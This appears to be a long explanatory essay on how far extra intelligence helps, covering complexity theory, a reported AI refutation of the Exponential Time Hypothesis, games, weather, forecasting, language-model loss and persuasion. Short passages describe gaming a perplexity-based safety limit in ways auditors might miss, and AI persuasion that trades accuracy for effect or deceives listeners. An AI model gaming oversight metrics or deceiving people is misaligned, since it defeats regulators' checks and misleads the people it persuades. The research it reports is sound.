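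As with guessing encryption keys, faster hardware hardly helps if the number of steps grows exponentially. Suppose a computer can just solve a problem of size 100 in a day. A computer a thousand times faster could solve these sizes in the same time:

| Steps needed | Largest size with a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| n | 100,000 |
| n² | about 3,160 |
| n³ | 1,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 |

Each extra variable doubles the search, so ten more multiply it by 1,024. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ settings a second could try every setting of 84 variables in a year. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", at one operation per setting, could do the same for 193 variables.

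A better algorithm can help more than a faster computer. Cook describes a 1985 method that solves 3-SAT with n variables in roughly 1.618ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is about 8 × 10²⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every assignment. The number of steps still grows exponentially, but a computer a thousand times faster can handle about 14 more variables in the same time, rather than 10.

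### Why the worst case is rarely the real case

P, NP and running times like these usually describe the worst case, which is the hardest input of a given size. Most inputs that matter in practice are easier. Engineers who design chips or check software routinely solve SAT problems with millions of variables. Their programs use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses the value of a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that records the cause, so it never repeats that combination of guesses. This works well because real designs have a lot of structure. The same programs can fail on random formulas with fewer than a thousand variables and about 4.3 clauses per variable, which have little structure.

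People also often accept a good answer instead of the best one. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, which is very hard to do exactly in the worst case. But if going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third, a polynomial-time algorithm from 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that some researchers believed this guarantee was the best possible, until a 2020 paper lowered the factor of 1.5 by 10⁻³⁶.

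Worst-case difficulty therefore only weakly limits useful ability. It also applies to people, so it doesn't show how far machines could surpass them. A machine could plan better routes than any group of human experts without ever finding the shortest possible one.

Code-breaking is the main exception, because people who design codes deliberately choose hard cases. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that other examples are running out of things people could do if P equalled NP that they can't already do by other means. "Optiland" is Fortnow's name for a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but still has secure codes. One of those benefits would be finding proofs efficiently. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of a research paper's proofs, but less than five years later it was finding new proofs.

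### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. If it is true, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A better algorithm might reduce the constant in the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

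Other researchers used ETH to derive limits for hundreds of other problems. If a fast algorithm for a problem would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, ETH implies that the problem has no fast algorithm. One example is finding k people in a group of n who all know one another. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, under ETH, no method can be much faster than trying every set of k people, which takes about nᵏ steps. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger.

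The evidence for ETH was thinner than this wide use suggests. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why people believed such conjectures. Besides personal opinion, Gasarch had two reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Many people had failed to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy, which seems too good to be true. For ETH, Gasarch had only the first kind of reason and wished for something like the second.

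On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted ETH. Both models had found their algorithms on 16 October, Anthropic's without any human input, according to the company. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT, and even count its solutions, in this time:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Up to the constant factor in the O, dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The running time therefore eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c, so it is subexponential, but still much slower than polynomial.

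The exponent shrinks extremely slowly relative to n. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) variables, 0.13n for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and 0.02n for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Majdoddin (2026) explains why in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables joined by links that carry bits. The number of solutions is a sum over every possible setting of those bits. The algorithm rewrites this sum as a combination of sums that take less computation, merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each further round squares the number of tables and divides the exponent by about 1.4. Halving the exponent therefore takes two rounds and raises the number of tables to the fourth power.

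Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but this is still subexponential, so it refutes ETH. Anthropic's covers the full result, but measures time on a simplified theoretical computer. Novaknown reports that on 6 November the independent researcher Carlos Toledo published computer checks of the step from that kind of machine to an ordinary computer for both proofs. Lean can't check whether a formal theorem means what its authors intended, so a person has to read it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's theorem and found that it correctly states the intended result.

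Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. Impagliazzo and Paturi are studying OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast".

### What the refutation changed

The refutation changed nothing in practice. Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything more sophisticated than try every setting. The version that achieves the stated running time searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. For the version in the main text, the threshold is about 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

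Anthropic's algorithm is no more usable. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin estimates that it would overtake the best earlier methods at about 2^33,858 clauses, and improves the algorithm, lowering that threshold to about 2^420, which is still about 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin proves that no algorithm built on the same plan can outperform those methods below about 2^6,000 variables. A practical algorithm would need a substantially different idea. Fortnow expects no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

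An upper bound on what machines could do based on ETH would therefore have been false in theory, but it would have held for every computer that could exist.

Many theoretical limits also still hold. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must form a connected network. A natural translation needs about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n is larger than the saving, which is less than √log n.

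Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. They show that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n / √log n eventually exceeds n^0.99. Under this hypothesis, most limits derived from ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form. For example, ETH implied that, for some positive c, no algorithm could take only 2^(c√n) steps to solve 3-SAT restricted to formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines. The Satisfiability Hypothesis instead rules out algorithms for this problem with exponents such as n^0.49.

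At least one limit was overturned. The Cluster Editing problem is to split a network into separate groups, with every member of a group linked to every other member, by adding or removing at most k links. Two researchers had conjectured that a subexponential algorithm existed, and others had refuted the conjecture by assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) uses the new 3-SAT result to prove that such an algorithm exists.

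A similar conjecture, about the 3SUM problem, failed the same month as ETH. The problem is to determine whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and most experts thought no algorithm could get the exponent below 2. Anthropic found one that takes n^1.9992 steps. Gasarch now suggests that nobody can do better than n^1.5, "at least until AI" does.

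### When a proof replaces a guess

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Phones, MRI scanners and audio software use it constantly. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n operations for n samples. For six decades nobody found a method whose number of operations grows more slowly, and many people assumed none existed.

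In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that computes the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer operations. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". The gain is also tiny in a similar result for multiplying whole numbers, where the tracking site Big O Speedrun lists the first improvement as replacing log n with log n to the power 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

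Then on 24 November OpenAI proved how far the improvement can go. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum is about n√log n operations, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, log n is about 20, so the best method would be about √20, or 4.5, times faster than the standard one, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI also published a Lean proof, which an outside researcher rebuilt and rechecked.

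This limit is much firmer than ETH because it covers even methods that nobody has invented. But it applies only to linear circuits, where each step multiplies two earlier values by fixed numbers and adds the results. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that multiply signal values together or choose their next step based on the data. A proved limit is only as general as the model of computation in the proof, and most proofs about speed cover far fewer algorithms than Turing's theorem, which applies to every program.

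Researchers can also be confident about the wrong limit. The standard way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations, and since 1969 mathematicians had been lowering the exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that the lowest possible exponent was 2. In October OpenAI found an algorithm that reached 2.25, and in November it proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25. Gasarch had been ready to believe that the October result was optimal if nobody improved on it for 35 days, but admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) to never having considered that someone might prove it. Gasarch compares this with the problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. People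 were sure for centuries that it was impossible, without knowing what a proof of impossibility would look like.

To prove that a problem is hard, you have to rule out every possible algorithm, and it is easy to rule out only the familiar ones by mistake. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) reject a published proof that SAT needs almost exhaustive search, because the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how all SAT algorithms work.

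P ≠ NP remains a conjecture. OpenAI's hundreds of results in early October brought a proof no closer, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes, and the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it tried. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes it as a long-recognised warm-up for P ≠ NP. The result shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a formula called the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. The proved minimum is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations the best known method takes, so the exact number needed is unknown.

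## How much different tasks reward more intelligence

Theorems such as OpenAI's for the Fourier transform limit the number of steps in a calculation. People mostly want a very intelligent machine for other tasks, such as winning a game, forecasting an election or finding a drug. Each of these tasks has its own limit on how well it can be done. People have already reached the limit at some tasks, so no machine could outperform them at everything, which is why the definition of ASI needs the word "virtually".

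### Games

In tic-tac-toe, Hutter's example of an absolute limit, more intelligence doesn't help once a player is competent. In checkers it helps slightly. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost only a handful of games in four decades, so perfect play can't have been far above his level.

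Chess leaves much more room to outperform people. Stockfish, the leading program, is rated about 3,650 on the lists that rank chess programs. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. Programs and people rarely play each other now, so the two scales may not match exactly. If they do, Carlsen at his best would score about one point in 85 games against Stockfish.

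The best chess programs may now be close to perfect play. They draw so many games from the normal starting position that organisers of computer championships use unbalanced starting positions. If perfect play leads to a draw, and Stockfish would draw 90% of its games against a perfect player and lose the rest, the perfect player would score 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. The 90% is a guess, though, and programs that draw with each other may share weaknesses that a perfect player would exploit.

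In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in 2016. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a head start of two stones and still won. Professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give the best human three or four stones. If they were right, programs have already closed much of the gap between the best human and perfect play.

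Even these programs have weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into misjudging large circular groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A machine can therefore be much better than people on average and still fall far short of the best possible performance in particular situations.

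Extra intelligence can make up for a limited disadvantage, and how large depends on the game. A version of the program Leela Chess Zero has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without one of its knights. But a lone king facing a king and queen loses within ten moves if the other side plays correctly, however intelligent the defender is.

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable. If someone chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die, every strategy against them wins, loses and draws a third of the time, so a superintelligence would do no better than a toddler. It would gain an advantage only against people who choose for themselves, because their choices have patterns.

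### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an error of δ₀, and the error doubles every d days. It reaches Δ, the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, after this many days:

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon, T, grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so even a huge improvement in measurement extends it only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days, and measuring a million times more accurately adds about 40. A more intelligent forecaster could build better instruments and use better equations, but each extra day would still require errors to be 1.4 times smaller.

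The atmosphere has a stricter limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that errors grow faster in small weather patterns than in large ones. An error in a thunderstorm spreads within hours, while one in a continental weather system takes days. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving the width of an eddy multiplies the time an error takes to spread from it by about 0.63. Suppose this time is five days for the largest eddies. Measuring eddies half as wide then adds 3.15 days to the horizon, the next halving adds about two, and so on:

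5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 13.5 days

The total never exceeds 13.5 days, even with perfect measurements of eddies a millimetre wide. Five days is only an illustrative figure, and large weather systems don't follow this rule exactly. But the usual estimate of the limit is also about two weeks. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that a tenfold improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by up to five days, compared with nearly seven under the simple formula.

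AI has improved forecasts within this limit. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast beat Europe's leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 comparisons of forecasts up to 15 days ahead. A 2025 result suggests that the limit might be further away. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, to fit the weather that followed, and its forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they chose those conditions with hindsight, and the longer horizon may not exist in the real atmosphere, because other researchers found in 2023 that a similar AI model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

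A chaotic system can be easier to control than to predict. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed pushes can keep such a system in a regular motion. This works because small changes have large effects, which is also why long forecasts fail. A machine that could measure and push a system often enough could control it without predicting it months ahead.

### Forecasting events

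Nobody has equations for elections and wars, but the accuracy of forecasts about them has a ceiling too. Suppose that all the available evidence supports a 70% chance of some event. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% has this expected penalty:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

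No forecast based on the same evidence can have a lower expected penalty. A forecast of 80% has an expected penalty of 0.22, which is hardly worse, and it would take over 300 questions like this one to tell the two forecasters apart reliably. When forecasts are already close to the best the evidence allows, more intelligence gains little on each question. A more intelligent forecaster could still do much better by finding evidence that others had missed.

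The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
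| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus bases these scores on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they typically gave it 99.7% as much.

The summer comparison is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The bot team included only the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters made it worse.

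Results elsewhere are similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that by July AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, another test. In late August they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

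None of this shows where the ceiling is. The two teams could be level because both have learned nearly all they can from the public evidence, or because both miss the same things. The first explanation will become much more likely if bots stay level with professionals for several more years while improving at everything else.

### Predicting text

Language models learn by predicting text, and developers measure this ability very precisely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score. A tester gives the model unfamiliar text and records the probability it assigns to each token, or piece of text, that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

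L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. If it gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or 0.77. Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.2 here, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice between about 2.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because the text so far doesn't settle what the writer will put next. This minimum is the irreducible entropy, H:

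L = H + D

D is the additional loss from the model's errors. For fair coin tosses, H is ln 2, or about 0.69, per toss, and no amount of intelligence can reduce it.

Nobody knows H for ordinary text, but researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extending it to infinite model size and data. The 2022 fit behind the Chinchilla scaling law gave 1.69 per token, while Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 when they reanalysed the data in 2024. The original fit gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, so a perfect predictor's loss would be only 13% lower.

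That 13% could contain most of what people value in intelligence. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem. Raising the probability the model assigns to the right answer from 1% to 100% would reduce the average loss by only 0.0005. A model can therefore be close to the minimum loss while performing well below the best possible level on hard problems.

Next-token prediction can reward intelligence beyond the human level. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do. Perfect prediction would also take more intelligence than writing the text did. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by its factors, but predicting the factors from the product requires solving a very hard problem.

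### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist describes modern AI as mostly making use of what comes from training a very good compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards.

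overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In terms of perplexity, the whole range runs only from 2.7 to 2.0.

Loss began to fall much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR estimates the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

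The faster rate can't last long. Falling by 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in under five years, and the minimum for real code must be above zero. If the minimum were, say, 0.5, the loss would reach it in about 20 months. Pachocki lists the unknown minimum among the problems with using perplexity as a limit.

The acceleration may have an ordinary explanation. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. This fits the earlier part of the record, in which pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

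Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss being flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. I think catching up explains a good part of OpenAI's acceleration, though probably not all of it if Anthropic's loss also started falling faster.

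### Why loss doesn't measure capability

The strongest evidence against treating loss as a measure of capability comes from models that share nearly the same loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

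| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored well below o3. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on this stage. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum capability but doesn't set a maximum.

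Perplexity is also easy to game. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an otherwise excellent model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's perplexity is infinite too. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

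Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Prediction still matters a lot. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75% of the original.

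Ord suggested that OpenAI's curve might be misleading because the test consists of code and newer models train on more of it. Ivanov got much the same result with web text and other material, which makes this objection less likely to matter, although Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models.

Neither METR's index nor Epoch's shows a jump in 2026 to match the fall in loss. Models also differ in how well they use additional reasoning tokens, and Techkoll reports that METR thinks progress on this could raise test scores while loss barely changes. METR's possible explanation for the missing jump is that OpenAI's models relied more on such gains before 2026 and more on better prediction since.

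### Persuasion

A persuader's success depends partly on the listener. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out the most a persuader can achieve with a perfectly rational listener. In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

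The best investigation for the prosecutor always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60%, of defendants. Exactly half of them are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. No investigation can do better, because the judge's average belief afterwards has to equal the original 30%:

highest chance of conviction = 30% ÷ 50% = 60%

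A more intelligent prosecutor couldn't raise this figure by arguing better. Real listeners can be deceived, flattered or worn down, so a machine could exceed the limit that applies to rational listeners, though nobody has a formula for how far.

Expert humans are below the ceiling for persuasion, wherever it is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than the debate champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity. The donations were real, so the result doesn't rest only on what people said they believed.

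Earlier experiments suggest that general intelligence isn't the main source of this advantage. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues showed nearly 26,000 people political messages from 24 language models of different sizes. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth their size. Most of the benefit of size came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the larger models already did almost perfectly.

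A second study that year involved about 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use added up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the listener. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So persuasion seems to reward extra general ability much less than chess does, at least in short political conversations, though such ability might matter more in a relationship lasting months.

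### Inference from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008) is a famous argument for the power of intelligence in science. In its story, a much more intelligent humanity receives images from the stars, one every ten years, and by the third has worked out a good deal about the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis after three frames of a falling apple.

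By the standard of Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight, scientists learn far less from their data than an ideal reasoner would. One black-and-white frame of 640 × 480 pixels, at eight bits each, contains about 2.5 million bits, while a program for a simple theory of physics might need only a few thousand.

The usual reply is that many theories fit the same data, and a bit helps only if the theories disagree about it. For an apple that falls one metre, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion, or a nanometre. If a camera locates the apple to within a millimetre in each frame, the expected evidence per frame is about:

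½ × (1 nanometre ÷ 1 millimetre)² = 5 × 10⁻¹³

This is in natural-logarithm units. Evidence strong enough for odds of a thousand to one would take about 14,000 years of film at 30 frames a second. Even that is an underestimate, because most of the nanometre would look like a very slightly different strength of gravity.

The calculation doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration. But a machine with the right theory on a long list would still have to identify it, either by simplicity, which can mislead, or by collecting better data.

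Physics has examples of both a shortage of theory and a shortage of data. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and astronomers had this data for 56 years before Einstein explained it in 1915. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't find it until 2012, because they first needed a powerful enough machine.

A more intelligent scientist can also learn more from each experiment, up to a limit. An experiment with two possible results provides at most one bit of information. Suppose exactly one of a million chemicals kills a bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. If the chemical still works in a mixture, a scientist can test half of the chemicals together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, and find it in 20 tests. Even a much more intelligent scientist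 couldn't guarantee finding it in fewer, because 19 yes-or-no results can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities.

### Experiments take time

Many experiments take a minimum amount of time that greater intelligence can't shorten. Human cells take about a day to divide, mice live for two or three years, and finding out whether a treatment keeps people alive for five years takes five years. Suppose developing a new drug takes ten years, with three spent thinking and seven spent waiting for results. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the seven years of waiting, so the work would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

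Better ideas can shorten the wait. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each half of a trial is:

n = 16 × (s/e)²

Here e is the drug's effect and s is the ordinary variation between patients, measured as a standard deviation. A trial of a drug whose effect is a tenth of s needs 1,600 patients in each group. If the effect is five times as large, the trial needs only 64 in each group. A machine that designed better drugs could therefore run smaller and perhaps quicker trials, but it would still have to wait for the drug to work.

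In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. Economists call the extra output from a little more of one input its marginal return. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The limits Amodei lists for intelligence include the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaos, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. The marginal return to intelligence falls wherever one of these holds back progress.

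Amodei still expects very large gains. The essay predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, about ten times the normal rate. One reason is that a few discoveries drive much of the progress, and some of them could have come earlier. Scientists knew about parts of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Greater intelligence could reveal many such overlooked uses. The tenfold figure is an informed guess, and reaching it would require AI to reduce the time spent waiting as well as the time spent thinking.

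AI agents have recently proved so much in mathematics probably partly because it needs no laboratory. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how quickly the same systems could develop a medicine or a new kind of power station. Even an ASI wouldn't be all-powerful, and Genewein and colleagues say it isn't certain that one could cure ageing or upload human brains.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought much more about how capable AI will become than about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what AI workers can do, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. This sort of analysis has sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket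 reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that a full list of attempts might look much worse.

The method doesn't require imagining how a superintelligence thinks. Epoch AI reasons that if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too.

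## The lower bound argument: many fast copies of a human-level mind

Epoch AI's reasoning about a billion expert-level AIs is a kind of lower bound. It starts from minds whose abilities are familiar and asks what a great many of them could do. The best-known argument for a floor under machine intelligence works the same way:

1. A computer can run a mind as capable as a human's.
2. Its owner can copy that mind cheaply.
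3. The copies can think faster than a brain.
4. They can divide up a job and combine their results.
5. Therefore machines can at least match a very large, very fast organisation of human experts.

No machine has to think of anything that a person couldn't.

### Which premises hold in 2026

The argument's safest premise is that an AI can be copied. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can duplicate an AI's memory along with its code, so a new copy starts with everything the original has learned. AI companies already run many copies of the same model at once. Training more human experts takes much longer. By one estimate, keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and each of them needed years of education. A company with artificial researchers could multiply their number by 18 within hours by reassigning computers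 from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The copying itself costs almost nothing, but running the copies costs money, and how much is a separate question.

Existing models already read and write much faster than people. They can take in several books in seconds, and a model that writes 80 tokens a second produces about 60 words a second, while a person speaks two or three. Their advantage in thinking speed may be smaller. If a model needs ten times as many words of reasoning as a person to solve the same problem, a 20-fold advantage in writing speed shrinks to a twofold advantage in solving the problem.

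Human-level ability is only partly established. AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, but Genewein and colleagues don't consider existing models general enough yet to count as AGI. They also define an AGI as matching a typical person, whereas copies doing the work of an organisation of experts would have to be as good as experts in the fields the job requires. They might reach that level quickly, because the owner could train one copy as a specialist and then run thousands of copies of it.

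The premise about dividing work holds for jobs that can be split into independent parts. In 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. When the parts of a job depend on each other, it is much less clear how well copies would cooperate. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical models would gain as much from working in a group.

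### Versions of the argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats speed and numbers as separate routes to superintelligence, either of which could be enough. *Superintelligence 5* lists the book's reasons for expecting speed: electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons and can communicate about two million times as fast. These ratios compare parts, so they don't show that a whole artificial mind would be a million times faster than a human one. Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it could do by first building something better. A collective superintelligence is directly good at work that splits into parts, and it could indirectly do whatever the other forms can, because each form could eventually build the others.

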